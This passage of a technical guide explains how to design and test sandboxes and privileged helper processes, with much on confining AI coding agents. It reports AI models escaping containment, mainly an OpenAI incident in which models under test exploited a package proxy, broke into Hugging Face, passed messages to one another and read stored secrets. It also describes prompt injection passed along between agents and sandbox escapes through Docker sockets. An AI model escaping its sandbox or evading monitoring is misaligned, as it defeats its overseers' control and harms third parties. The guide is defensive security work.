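| macOS service lookup | The app's sandbox profile | The kernel attaches the sender's identity to each message | Unsandboxed programs |
| Android Binder with SELinux | The central policy | The kernel supplies the caller's user and process IDs | No client, until the policy allows it |
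| Unix socket pair | The process that created the pair | By the socket on which the request arrives | Only processes that receive an end of the pair |
| Mojo in Chromium | The browser process | By the page to which it tied the connection | Every page of the relevant kind, once a developer registers the service |
| seL4 endpoint | A program that already holds a capability to it | By a number that the kernel delivers with the request | Only programs that receive a capability |

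Handing over connections takes more planning, because it requires knowing in advance which processes will need to communicate. As the entry for Mojo shows, it also doesn't guarantee narrow access, since a parent process can give a child far more than it needs.

Many systems combine the two designs. A Flatpak app that needs a scanner can look up the USB portal by name, but the lookup only connects it to the portal. The portal then asks the user for permission and returns a file descriptor for that one device. An attacker who controls the app can ask the portal for other devices that the app's package lists, but can't open one unless the user agrees.

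### Socket pairs and open files on Unix

Unix has had the necessary parts for decades. An image viewer can use them to give a separate decoder one picture:

1. The viewer creates a socket pair, which is two sockets already connected to each other.
2. It starts the decoder with one of the sockets, and each process closes its copy of the other's end.
3. It opens the picture for reading and sends the open file's descriptor through the socket.
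4. The kernel adds an entry for the open file to the decoder's table, usually under a different number.
5. The decoder reads the picture and sends back pixels.

The two sockets have no name, according to Arch Linux's copy of the Linux manual page *UNIX(7)*, so no other process can connect to them by guessing. For the same reason, the viewer can forbid the decoder to connect to anything else without cutting off this channel. The Landlock rule introduced in Linux 7.1 applies when the kernel looks up a socket by its path, according to Salaün's summary of changes, and a socket pair never goes through that lookup.

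The viewer passes the decoder an open file descriptor instead of a path, so the decoder still has the original file if someone later puts a different one at that path. The decoder gets only the access that the viewer chose when opening the file. The viewer must open the picture read-only, because a descriptor opened for writing would let a compromised decoder change it.

Directory descriptors need more care than file descriptors because, outside Capsicum's capability mode, a process that holds one may be able to use `..` to reach the directories above it. Chromium's *Security Tips for IPC*, written for the browser's older messaging system, therefore recommends sending descriptors for files but not for directories.

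The decoder can also send descriptors to the viewer, up to 253 in one message. A viewer that doesn't need them can receive messages without providing space for descriptors, and the kernel will then discard any that arrive.

Linux can report the user and process at the other end of a socket, but this report is misleading for a socket pair because the kernel records the identity when a process creates the pair. If the viewer creates it and the decoder then switches to an account with fewer rights, Linux still reports the viewer's identity for the decoder's end. The viewer should instead create a separate pair for each decoder and identify each decoder by its socket. Even this identifies only the connection, because a compromised decoder could pass its socket to another process it can reach.

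### Mojo in Chromium

Unix sockets carry bytes that each program has to interpret. In Mojo, Chromium's messaging system, developers describe each interface in a file that lists its requests and the type of every value, and a tool generates the code that packs and unpacks the messages. A value that doesn't fit its type never reaches the code that would act on it.

Chromium's *Intro to Mojo & Services* explains how a renderer gets access to a service in the browser process. Each frame, meaning a page or another page embedded in it, starts with a connection to an object in the browser process called a `BrowserInterfaceBroker`. To use, say, a location service:

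1. The renderer creates a message pipe, which has two ends.
2. It keeps one end for sending and can queue requests on it straight away.
3. It sends the other end to the broker, inside a message that names the interface it wants.
4. The browser process checks whether its developers have registered that interface for frames.
5. If they have, it connects the pipe to code that acts for this one frame. If not, it treats the request as a bad message and may end the renderer.

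Chromium's *Mojo “Style” Guide* puts all policy in the browser process, including decisions about sizes, permissions and web addresses. The renderer can only make requests and work within what it receives. The browser process also controls how long each connection lasts.

The broker is also a small directory of names. Unlike with D-Bus, each frame has its own broker, so the browser process can already identify which website a request comes from, and the broker lists only the interfaces developers registered for frames. But the list depends on the kind of frame, not on what a particular page needs, so an attacker who controls the renderer for a recipe site can request every interface that any site could.

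The browser process therefore needs its own checks on interfaces that only some pages should have. Chromium's built-in settings pages use powerful interfaces, and the browser process must confirm that it created the calling process for such a page. It must also check for itself whether an unfinished feature is switched on, because a compromised renderer could switch the feature on.

### Endpoints and badges in seL4

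In seL4, a program can reach anything outside its own memory only through capabilities. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that leaves jobs such as file storage to ordinary programs, and has about 10,000 lines of C. According to its manual, researchers have proved that, for certain configurations, the code matches its specification.

Each program has a table of capabilities in memory that only the kernel can change. To make a request, the program gives the position of a capability in its table, much as a Unix process gives a descriptor number. Programs exchange messages through endpoints, kernel objects where senders and receivers wait for each other. A server with several clients can use one endpoint for all of them:

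1. The server starts with a capability to the endpoint that has no badge. A badge is a number attached to a capability.
2. For each client, it creates a copy of the capability with a different badge and only the rights that the client needs.
3. It gives each client its copy.
4. A client sends a request by using its copy.
5. The kernel checks the client's rights and delivers the request together with the badge.
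6. The server identifies the client from the badge and answers through a reply capability, which works once and leads only to the caller.

The client can't change or remove its badge. On a 64-bit machine a badge has 64 bits, so the server can also use it to encode which object or operation the capability is for.

seL4's *IPC*, a tutorial, shows how easily a server can undermine this. Its two clients begin with the same capability, which has no badge, and the server then sends each a copy with one. But the server takes the badge number from the client's own message, so a malicious client could claim the other's number. This is harmless in an exercise, but in a real system the server should choose the numbers. Clients should also never hold a capability without a badge, since one that controls its own table could make itself a copy with any badge it liked.

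A badge, like a socket, identifies a capability rather than the program using it. If one client could give its capability to another, the server could not tell their requests apart. The kernel transfers capabilities in a message only if the sender holds a separate grant right for that endpoint; otherwise it delivers the message without them. A designer can therefore let two programs exchange messages without letting them share rights, which is harder with Unix sockets.

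In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) uses these parts to build a team of AI agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. Every agent and every tool runs as a separate program. A bank tool has four functions, and each agent gets a capability only for the functions its job requires, so one agent can approve payments and another can make them, but neither can do both. The bank tool looks up the badge in a table to identify the calling agent and the function, and never reads a name from the request. Its record of who approved a payment is therefore correct even if an attacker controls the agent and has it claim to be another.

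A tool call blocks the agent until the tool returns, which would be impractical between agents, since one may take minutes to finish its work. Alhindi connects pairs of agents through two regions of shared memory, one for tasks and one for replies. Each agent can write to only one region, so any text in the other must come from its partner. These connections are fixed before the machine starts, which suits an accounts office but not a team of agents that creates new ones as it works.

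### Designing the requests

A private connection is safe only if the requests it carries are safe. The table compares a risky interface with a better one for each of five rules. The cookie and teleporter examples come from Chromium, and the file path example comes from Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox/IPCguide*.

| Rule | Risky interface | Better interface |
|---|---|---|
| Offer narrow operations | `RunGit(arguments)` | `PushToReviewBranch(commit)` |
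| Don't ask callers who they are | `GetCookies(url)` | `GetCookies()`, on a connection tied to one site |
| Don't accept paths | `OpenFile(path)`, which returns an open file | `CreateTemporaryFile()`, which returns an open file |
| Rule out requests in the wrong state | `SetStart(place)`, `SetEnd(place)` and `Teleport(goat)` | `Create(start, end)`, which returns a teleporter that accepts `Teleport(goat)` |
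| Be able to withdraw permission | `GetToken()`, which returns a secret | `OpenRepository()`, which returns a connection that the helper can close |

Git's command line has options that run other programs, so a helper that passes any arguments to Git gives its caller access to nearly everything the helper holds, including its token. Mozilla advises developers to treat the less privileged process as a virtual machine running untrusted code, and to consider the worst it could do with the interface.

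A renderer should request only the cookies of the site it is showing, but a compromised one could request the user's bank cookies. The browser process already has a record of which site each frame belongs to, so it doesn't need the renderer to supply this information. Similarly, Chromium warns against telling a child process the ID that the browser process uses for it, because a developer might later accept that ID as proof of identity, and a compromised process can send any ID.

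The file-path request makes the helper a confused deputy, like the viewer that opened any file its decoder named. Returning a descriptor instead of the file's contents doesn't help, because the sandboxed process still chooses the file.

Sometimes a renderer has to send the browser process a file name, for instance when a website suggests one for a download. Chromium advises ending the renderer if the name contains any directories, since an uncompromised renderer would never send that. The browser process then removes leading dots and other risky parts, and itself adds the path of the downloads folder. A compromised renderer can still choose an odd name for the download, but it can't overwrite `~/.bashrc`.

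Suppose an interface for creating a teleporter takes the start and end in separate requests. It then has to handle a caller that skips one. Requiring both places in a single creation request prevents this. Where the order of requests still matters, the helper has to track it, as OpenSSH's monitor does with its table of permitted requests. A browser process that receives a request at the wrong time should report a bad message and end the renderer. It shouldn't use a check that crashes the browser process on failure, because an attacker could then bring down the whole browser. The function that reports a bad message doesn't stop the code that called it. Developers surprisingly often forget to return afterwards, so the code continues with the bad input.

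Valid requests can still carry harmful numbers. Mozilla gives the example of a process that reports a picture's width and height. Suppose a compromised decoder reports 65,536 for each, at one byte per pixel. The picture would need 4,294,967,296 bytes, but a 32-bit calculation wraps round to zero. A viewer that doesn't check for this overflow will allocate no memory for the pixels and then write them out of bounds. Large messages in shared memory are open to the same check-to-use race as file names in a system-call filter, so Chromium tells developers to copy such data before reading it.

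### Withdrawing permission

A helper can't take back a token it has sent to another process, and the token works until its issuer cancels it. An open file on Unix has much the same problem, because the sender can close only its own copy. A helper that may need to end access should keep the file and answer individual requests for its contents. Miller, Yee and Shapiro describe the general method in *Capability Myths Demolished*. Alice gives Bob access only to a forwarder, which passes his requests on to an object, and she keeps the means to switch the forwarder off.

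When a capability is revoked in seL4, the kernel deletes every copy derived from it, wherever the copies are. A server that keeps the original of each client's badged capability can therefore cut off one client without affecting the others. The tutorial's server deletes its original after sending the copy, so it could cut off one client only by revoking everyone's access. A server must use a separate operation to cancel requests with a given badge that are already waiting at the endpoint.

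Closing a connection can introduce flaws. In Chromium, the code that handles a renderer's requests often uses an object that represents the frame. A compromised renderer can send many requests and then close the frame. The browser process may delete the frame's object while requests are still waiting, and when the next request is processed, the handler will use memory that has already been released. The Chromium project suggests tying the handler's lifetime to the object it depends on, or using a kind of pointer that shows when the object has been deleted.

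### Chromium's review of new interfaces

Chromium's developers include a specialist reviewer when they change the messages that processes exchange. Chromium's *IPC Reviews* compares the browser process to a kernel, with these messages as its system calls. The reviewer considers three questions:

- Which processes does the connection join, which way does data flow, and is either end untrustworthy?
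- What new powers does the change give to an untrustworthy process, and could an attacker abuse them?
- What breaks if an attacker sends malicious values?

For the last question, a developer may have assumed that a list describing a point in space always has three numbers. The receiving code must check the list's length, but defining a type with exactly three fields is better because nobody can then send a point with the wrong number of values.

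Reviewers read the code at both ends of a channel, because a description of the messages doesn't show what the receiver does with them. Chromium therefore asks developers not to add a request until they have written the code that handles it, since the request could otherwise pass review before there was any handling code to examine. This review is separate from the security review of whole features, and Chromium acknowledges complaints that it is slow. Chromium recommends involving a reviewer early, since a late objection can force a redesign.

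Mojo itself has had serious flaws. In March 2025, Google fixed one on Windows, CVE-2025-2783, that attackers had used to get past Chrome's sandbox. The fix tightened the checks on handles, the Windows counterpart of file descriptors, that processes pass to one another.

### Permitted requests that do harm

A channel limits which requests a process may make, but doesn't prevent it from making a wrong one. In Alhindi's accounts team, the approval agent is supposed to approve payments, so the kernel delivers its approval even if a false invoice has deceived it. In tests with simulated banking and chat tasks, seL4's limits blocked most attacks. The attacks that succeeded all used only functions that the user's task required, and about half of them used the function for sending money to pay the attacker.

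Harmful text can also move along permitted channels. A supplier's email may contain an instruction that the email agent repeats to the invoice agent, which repeats it to the agent that coordinates the team. The design allows each of these messages, and the kernel does not inspect their contents.

Narrower functions reduce the damage. A function that can pay only suppliers on a fixed list would prevent a payment to a stranger, but not a payment of the wrong amount to a listed supplier. To catch that error, the payment tool has to check the payment against the order and the delivery record before sending it.

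## Limiting what privileged helper processes can be made to do

Most helpers exist because one part of a program needs a right that would be dangerous in the part that reads untrusted data. A payment tool, for example, must be able to move money so that the agents calling it do not need that ability.

### What a helper adds to the risk

A helper has rights that the sandboxed process lacks, and it reads messages that an attacker may have written. The code that reads them can have bugs even in a carefully built messaging system, as the flaws in Chromium's Mojo show.

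Many helpers also outlive the processes they serve. An image decoder can exit after one picture, but a daemon may run for months, so an attacker can keep trying to compromise it, and data left over from one request can affect a later one. If the helper has many clients, an attacker who takes it over through one of them gains the rights it holds for all the others.

An attacker may not need to take over a privileged helper, because one that works as its developers intended can still become a confused deputy.

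### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded which language features people used, and stored this information in a file in the same directory, `(SYSX)STAT`. To let the compiler write to that file, the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

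Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in `(SYSX)BILL`, and one user learned that name and gave it to the compiler. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had its license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler was running with two sets of rights, the user's and its own. If A(s, f) means that s may write to file f, the system let the compiler write to f when

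A(user, f) or A(compiler, f)

The compiler had permission to write to the billing file and the user did not, but the compiler's permission alone was enough to allow the write. Codex's write-restricted tokens on Windows allow a write only if two conditions both hold. A similar rule requiring both the compiler and the user to have permission would have protected the billing records, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording statistics, because users had no permission to write to the statistics file.

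Hardy considers having the compiler check the name it receives, but finds no check that works. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, so the compiler could not refuse them all. Some users might have legitimate access to SYSX, so the compiler could not refuse that directory either. A list of forbidden files would need a new entry whenever someone put another sensitive file there. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff gave the compiler its license. To notice the problem, they would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

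Tymshare's first remedy was a new system call that let a program choose which set of rights to use for each request. The compiler could then open the debugging file with only the user's rights, so an attempt to open the billing file that way would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two sets of rights, and programs also had rights over things other than files. The rules for opening a file had meanwhile grown so complicated that the last version Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

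Capabilities remove the need to choose. The compiler starts with a capability for the statistics file and has no other right in SYSX. The user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of the file's name. The compiler writes statistics through its own capability and debugging output through the user's. A user who may not write to the billing file has no capability for that file to give the compiler, and the file's name alone does not grant access.

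UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, translates this into Unix terms:

1. The user starts a launcher, a small program with few rights of its own.
2. The launcher opens the debugging file. If the user may not write to that file, the attempt fails here.
3. The launcher passes the open descriptor to the compiler, under a number that both programs have agreed on, such as 3.
4. The compiler writes its debugging output to descriptor 3 and never handles a file name.

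An administrator still has to arrange for the compiler to receive a descriptor for the statistics file, which the user can't open. The compiler must also lose its general right to write in SYSX. Otherwise, the same attack will work through any other option that accepts a file name.

### When the caller has no capability to pass

Hardy's solution works because the user already had the right to write to the debugging file and could pass that right on. A sandboxed process often contacts a helper because it can't open the file or make the connection itself, so it has nothing to pass on.

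In that case, someone other than the sandboxed process should choose the object. The user can choose it through a file dialog, or the designer can choose it in advance by binding each connection to particular functions, as in Alhindi's accounts team. If neither is possible, the helper has to check a name or address from a process it can't trust, which puts it in much the same position as the compiler. Network proxies usually work this way, because nobody can list in advance every page or package that a program will request.

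### The arithmetic of several helpers

Suppose each helper has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could use, and the chances are independent. The probability that all n helpers are free of such flaws is 0.95ⁿ, so the probability that at least one has a usable flaw is

P(n) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The formula gives 5% for one helper, 18.5% for four and 40.1% for ten. The 5% is only an illustration, but the formula helps compare improvements. Removing one of four helpers lowers the total from 18.5% to 14.3%. Reviewing one of them thoroughly enough to cut its own chance from 5% to 1% lowers the total to 15.1%, and someone has to repeat the review as the code changes.

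Flaws in helpers that share code are not independent. If four helpers use the same message-parsing library, and a flaw in that library is the only risk, the chance of a usable flaw stays at 5%, but an attacker who finds one can take over all four helpers.

If each helper runs in its own sandbox, an attacker must exploit a flaw in the helper and then another in its sandbox to reach anything beyond the helper's own rights. If each helper and each sandbox independently has a 5% chance of a usable flaw, the chance of getting through both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, for one helper and about 1% for at least one of four. The chance of gaining the rights of at least one of the four helpers is still 18.5%, so confinement does little good if each helper legitimately holds a powerful token.

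### Trusting the caller's environment

Some helpers fail because they accept more from a caller than its requests. Setuid programs are helpers that users start themselves. The standard example is `passwd`, which has to update a password database that its users can't write to.

The caller of a setuid program also chooses its arguments, environment variables, working directory and open descriptors. An attacker can therefore set up much of the process's state before the program's own code runs. Linux's program loader ignores the most dangerous environment variables when it starts a setuid program, but the program must handle everything else safely.

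In January 2022, Qualys disclosed CVE-2021-4034, a flaw in `pkexec`, a setuid program that many Linux distributions install by default. `pkexec` runs a command as another user if a policy allows it. Because of an error in how it handled its arguments, a caller could restore an unsafe environment variable after the loader had removed it. Any local user could use this to become root, whatever the policy allowed. The flaw had existed since the first version in 2009.

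Inside a sandbox that sets `no_new_privs`, `pkexec` runs without root's rights, so a flaw in it gains an attacker nothing new.

Container toolkits can have the same kind of flaw. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers access to a machine's graphics processors, and some of its code runs as root outside the container while the container starts. In 2025, the security firm Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a vulnerability in which this privileged code accepted environment variables from the container's image. Someone who supplied a malicious image could therefore run code as root on the host machine. This was especially serious for cloud services that let customers run their own images on shared machines.

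A system service is less exposed to these mistakes because the system starts it in an environment the caller has never touched, and the caller can only send it messages. If a privileged program has to start at an untrusted party's request, its launcher should begin with an empty environment and add the values the program needs. Copying the caller's environment and deleting the variables known to be dangerous is riskier, because the list of dangerous variables may be incomplete.

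A caller can also influence a helper through files. Claude Code's users can exempt particular commands from its sandbox. Anthropic's example is `docker compose`, which starts containers according to a file normally kept in the project folder. The agent can edit that file from inside the sandbox and then run `docker compose` outside it, with all the user's rights. The exempted command is then a confused deputy, a risk Anthropic warns about in its documentation. A narrower exemption reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the file still determines what the permitted command does.

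Anthropic applies stricter rules to files that control Claude Code itself. Some settings files in a project can make Claude Code start hooks or local MCP servers, which run outside the sandbox. The sandbox blocks commands running inside it from writing to these files. Users can't exempt individual files from this rule, but they can turn off file restrictions altogether.

### Failing to enforce the stated rule

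A helper can also fail to enforce a sound rule. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes such a flaw in the open-source runtime that Claude Code's sandbox is built on. If a policy listed no allowed domains, the runtime did not properly enforce its network limits, so sandboxed code could make requests outside the sandbox. Version 0.0.16 fixed the flaw.

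Someone who wanted to block all network access would naturally have left the list empty, and would have got weaker protection than someone who allowed one domain. Programmers can easily make this kind of error because an empty list may mean either that nothing is allowed or that nobody has set a limit. Users are unlikely to notice it because programs that don't need the network keep working normally.

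Tests should therefore include the extreme policies: an empty list, a list with one entry, and a missing configuration file. Each test must attempt a connection that the policy forbids, because a successful permitted connection proves only that the helper is running.

### Offering more than the caller needs

Exposing Docker's daemon to an agent is dangerous even though the daemon enforces its own rules correctly. The agent may need it only to start a test database, but access to the daemon's socket amounts to control of the machine.

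Vendors generally treat this as the user's choice. *Advanced configurations*, in Docker's January 2026 documentation for running agents in sandboxes, describes an option that places the machine's Docker socket inside the sandbox. Docker warns that the agent could then escape and recommends the option only for people who fully trust the code the agent is working with, which excludes most cases in which anyone would want a sandbox.

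Anthropic similarly warns in its documentation that allowing the Docker socket "effectively grants access to the host system" and asks users to consider carefully any socket they allow. On macOS, a separate setting lets sandboxed commands connect to every service listening on the same machine. Anthropic warns that a command can then use a service that doesn't require authentication, such as a debugger, to act outside the sandbox.

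The software company makandra gives sandboxed commands access to all Unix sockets (*Claude Code Sandbox*, Hartherz, 2026). It considers the risk acceptable because Claude Code otherwise can't run the company's tests inside the sandbox, and would either do its job badly or run unsandboxed more often. This argument has some merit, because an unsandboxed command can use all the same sockets and also write to the user's files directly.

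But makandra's configuration also approves sandboxed commands automatically. Outside the sandbox, a command would normally need a person's approval unless a rule already allowed it. If a Docker daemon is running and the user has permission to control it, an attacker directing the agent can take over the machine without anyone seeing an approval prompt. Someone who needs to open all the sockets could keep the sandbox and turn automatic approval off.

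A reachable service counts as a flaw when the product exposes it by default. The nono sandbox, for example, has an entry in the US vulnerability database because its policies left local sockets open. An exposure that users create through a documented setting gets no such entry. Updating the software won't close it and a scan for known vulnerabilities won't report it, so a reviewer has to look for it in the settings.

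Some products avoid the choice by giving the agent its own daemon. According to Arrange Act Assert, a programming blog, Docker Sandboxes now runs a separate Docker engine for each session inside a small virtual machine. The agent can start any container there, and an attacker who controls that daemon gains control of the virtual machine rather than the developer's computer. By default, however, the sandbox still shares the project folder with the computer and lets the agent write to it, so an attacker could still reach the computer through altered build scripts.

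### Claude Code's proxies

Proxies are common helpers for coding agents, because an agent usually needs to contact a few services without being able to contact everything. As a general pattern, Anthropic recommends that a proxy outside the agent's environment add the key to each request, so the agent can use a service without seeing the key.

Claude Code on the web, which runs each session in a sandbox in the cloud, applies this to git. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, a push to GitHub goes like this:

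1. The git program in the sandbox connects to a proxy and presents a limited credential made for that proxy.
2. The proxy checks the credential.
3. It examines the request itself, for example to confirm that the push goes only to the branch configured for the session.
4. It attaches the user's real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

The real token never enters the sandbox, so an attacker who controls the session is limited in the same way as one who controls the command runner in the earlier example.

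This protection depends heavily on the third step. The proxy has to parse git requests that an attacker may have written and interpret them as GitHub will. If it misidentifies the branch a request would change, it could approve a request it should have refused. Anthropic does not say whether one proxy process serves many sessions. If one does, an attacker who took over that process could use other people's tokens too.

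On a developer's own computer, Claude Code uses a local proxy, which on Linux is the only route sandboxed commands have to the network. Users can "mask" a secret so that sandboxed commands see only a placeholder that changes every session. When a command sends a request containing the placeholder to a permitted host, the proxy substitutes the real secret.

To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the command's traffic, which requires a setting that Anthropic describes as experimental. If the user masks a secret but leaves this setting off, the proxy sends the placeholder unchanged, so the secret stays private but the service rejects the request.

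By default, the proxy inserts a masked secret in requests to every host that the sandbox may contact. This is risky because one of those hosts may display or log the requests where an attacker can read them. The user can instead list specific hosts for each secret, and a GitHub token should go only to `api.github.com`.

Masking also stops an attacker from stealing the token but not from using it. The local proxy does not filter requests by operation, so an attacker in the sandbox can make GitHub do anything the token permits. The command's designed reach includes all of those operations, whereas on the web a push can reach only one branch. A developer who relies on masking should therefore create a token with few permissions.

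Anthropic has also had to prevent the local proxy from becoming a confused deputy. Claude Code ignores masking rules in a project's settings files, because a malicious project could otherwise use them to make the proxy send the user's token to an attacker's server. It accepts these rules only from the user, an administrator or the command that started the session.

Another problem was that, before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address an allowed host name resolved to, even one belonging to the developer's own machine. The sandboxed command couldn't reach services there, but the proxy could, because it runs outside the sandbox. Whoever controlled the address records for an allowed name could have directed the proxy to a private service. The proxy now refuses a name that resolves only to local addresses, including the address where cloud machines commonly obtain credentials.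 It skips this check when it forwards traffic through a company's own proxy, since that proxy does the lookup.

### OpenAI's shared package proxy

OpenAI's research sandboxes had a helper for installing software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident, models in training and evaluation often needed packages, but OpenAI did not want their containers to contact public registries directly. The containers instead used an internal package proxy that ran JFrog's Artifactory. During the incident, previously unknown flaws in this proxy gave models under test access to the internet, which they used to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets.

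The package proxy and Claude Code's git proxy both sat between an untrusted process and something it was not supposed to hold, but their designs differed considerably.

| | Git proxy for Claude Code on the web | OpenAI's package proxy before the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Built for this one job | A general product with many functions |
| Credential in the sandbox | Limited, and made for the proxy | The same one for many workloads |
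| What it keeps from the sandbox | The user's git token | A route to the internet |
| What a caller can do without exploiting a flaw | Use git, with pushes limited to one branch | Download packages, and store files that other workloads can read |

The comparison does not prove that Anthropic's proxy would have withstood the same models. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards deliberately turned off, and Anthropic has not described a comparable test of its git proxy. But the table does list rights that a package proxy did not need to offer. Although OpenAI had isolated the containers from one another, models in separate runs used the shared credential to leave messages for one another in the proxy, without needing to exploit a flaw.

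In early July, after finding that models had taken control of the proxy, OpenAI first tried to repair it by rebuilding it, removing the shared credential from new workloads, blocking the vulnerable functions and restricting the kinds of request that models could send. These measures dealt with the flaws OpenAI knew about, but on July 8, a day after the cybersecurity evaluations resumed, models began using a different one. Artifactory was still a large program that read whatever the models sent, and it still had internet access.

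On July 20, after linking its models to the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI blocked the research containers from using Artifactory, which it later removed from that environment. It moved all of these workloads into small virtual machines and at first blocked all their outgoing connections.

The report's action plan goes further:

- Untrusted or high-risk model code has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
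- Two separate layers limit its network access, one at the sandbox and one in the infrastructure of the surrounding cluster.
- High-risk workloads may not reach the internet either directly or through another service. They can use only a cached copy of internet content, and only if a task needs it. Other research workloads may fetch live pages if OpenAI approves the case.
- Technical controls are meant to prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits or opening new routes out.
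- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still reach.

Before the incident, the containers had no direct internet access, but OpenAI acknowledges that this was not enough because they could reach and exploit services that had it. The ban on internet access through another service limits what a container can reach in the worst case, whereas the old rule limited only the access each container had directly.

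OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that compromising a supporting service should not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI also now requires stronger sandboxes both for code that a model writes and for software, such as helper processes, that an attacker could compromise while it processes a model's output.

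The reason for confining helpers had become clear on July 19, when models got from a package proxy container to its host machine, and from there to other systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

OpenAI says the redesign came at great cost and delayed its research, and many workloads remained paused in August while engineers moved them to the new environments. The redesign also missed a helper. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 20 a model in training got online through a badly configured DNS server. A DNS server turns host names into addresses, and it acts as a helper because it accepts requests from a sandbox and may contact other machines to answer them.

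OpenAI halted its top training work for 11 days. It has since removed live web access from all training of its most advanced models, which now search and browse a cached copy of the web. According to Constantin, full isolation is not yet possible because tests still need some outside connections to run and to let people watch them. The process at the other end of each connection needs the same scrutiny as the package proxy.

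A cache gives this protection only if the process that serves it has no route to the internet. If that process fetches missing pages on request, it is acting as a proxy again. It is safer to split the work between a fetcher and a server. The fetcher has internet access, downloads what a person has listed, and never reads a message from the sandbox. The server answers the sandbox from the stored copies and has no internet access.

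The developer in the earlier example could divide the package helper in this way. Data would flow from the fetcher to the server to the command runner, but nothing would flow back to the fetcher. Leaving aside kernel flaws, the command runner's worst-case reach would fall from five resources to three: the workspace, the git token and the model key. The developer would have to keep the list of packages outside the workspace, since the command runner could otherwise edit it to send instructions to the fetcher. However, the agent would have to stop and wait whenever it needed a package that wasn't on the list.

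### A procedure for each helper

A designer can take the helpers in a system one at a time and work through these steps:

1. **Try to remove it.** The parent may be able to open the file, make the connection or download the packages before the sandboxed process starts. If so, the sandboxed process receives the result and never has a helper to attack.

2. **Confine elevated rights to setup.** Work that needs an administrator's rights only once belongs in a separate program that exits when it has finished, as Codex's setup program does on Windows. A helper that needs such rights later, like OpenSSH's monitor, should accept very few requests and only at the stages where they make sense.

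3. **Give each client its own helper.** A private socket pair is the simplest channel. If the client has to connect by name instead, another process might connect first, possibly one running under the same account. QNX's *Privilege separation* (2024), part of the documentation for an operating system common in cars, therefore advises the helper to check both the credentials and the process ID of whoever connects, reject anyone but the expected child, and accept no more connections after that. If clients need the same data, such as a package cache, their helpers can share a read-only copy.

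4. **Remove its spare rights.** The helper should hold only what this client's requests require. Hardy's compiler needed one statistics file and had a whole directory. A git helper for one project should have a token for one repository, and a server of stored packages needs no internet access.

5. **Put it in a sandbox.** The helper reads hostile messages, so it should go through the same steps as any other subprocess. If its messages are complicated, the code that parses them may need a process of its own.

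6. **Write down what an attacker would gain by taking it over.** This is the helper's own worst-case reach. If it includes something that would be unacceptable to lose, the designer has to return to the first step or move that right to a helper with a simpler job.

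## Testing the limits and measuring what they save

A designer's list of what an attacker would gain from each process is a prediction, and parts of it may be wrong. Ordinary tests seldom reveal the mistakes, because a program with too many rights still does its job. It is more useful to test each process as if an attacker already controlled it.

### A stand-in for the attacker

The tester replaces the real code in the sandbox with a harmless program that attempts everything the process should be unable to do. The tester doesn't have to find a real flaw in a decoder or trick a language model first, because the test concerns only what happens after such an attack succeeds.

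The stand-in must start with the same access an attacker would have. The usual launcher must start it with the same account, descriptors, environment and filters, because starting it from a terminal would test only the terminal's rights. It should make its attempts at the point where the real process would begin to read untrusted data.

In the earlier example of a coding agent, the command runner should hold only the workspace. On a spare account with decoy files, its stand-in could try the following:

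| Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Write a file in the workspace | Succeeds |
| Read a decoy key in `~/.ssh` | Fails |
| Add a line to `~/.bashrc` | Fails |
| Look for the model key and git token in its environment | Finds neither |
| Connect to a test server on the internet | Fails |
| Connect to a decoy container-daemon socket and a decoy abstract socket | Fails |
| Attach to another process of the same user | Fails |
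| Ask the git helper to push to a second branch | The helper refuses |
| Start a child process that repeats all of these attempts | Same results |

The first attempt should succeed, confirming that the stand-in works. If a limit kills the process at the first violation, as OpenBSD's `pledge` does, each attempt needs a new process.

Testers of AI agents could copy several access attempts that Pirch and colleagues used. In one, a skill tries to read another skill's private log file. In another, an ordinary tool call tries to write directly into the agent's memory.

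The tester should judge the results from outside the sandbox, because the stand-in may report a failed connection even when the test server received its data. AgentDojo, a widely used set of security tests for AI agents, does this with scoring code that inspects the simulated environment after each run, for instance to check whether an email was sent, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

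The same stand-in should also run once with no limits. If an attempt fails without them too, its failure in the sandbox is not evidence that the sandbox works, since the path may be misspelled or the test server may be down. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, tested a gateway that checks each action an AI agent proposes. One of the attacks, removing a user from a Slack workspace, failed in every run even without the gateway, so its failure with the gateway on was not evidence of protection.

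Removing one limit on purpose is another useful check. At least one forbidden attempt should then succeed. If none does, the tests don't cover that limit. Muruaga's gateway forbids certain combinations of actions, such as reading private data and then sending a message outside. With a complete set of rules, it stopped all 544 data-theft attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark. After Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the rules, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded.

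These tests need repeating at every release and on every supported kernel version, because tools such as Landlock offer different limits on different kernels. If the program depends on a limit that an older kernel lacks, the test should confirm that the program refuses to start there. A stand-in still attempts only what its author thought of and doesn't search for unknown flaws in the kernel or the helpers.

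### Catching new rights

A process can gain rights that nobody decided to give it, for example when a developer forgets to close a file before starting a child process or adds a library that opens a socket. An automatic check can catch this by comparing each process's rights with an approved list that the developers keep beside the source code.

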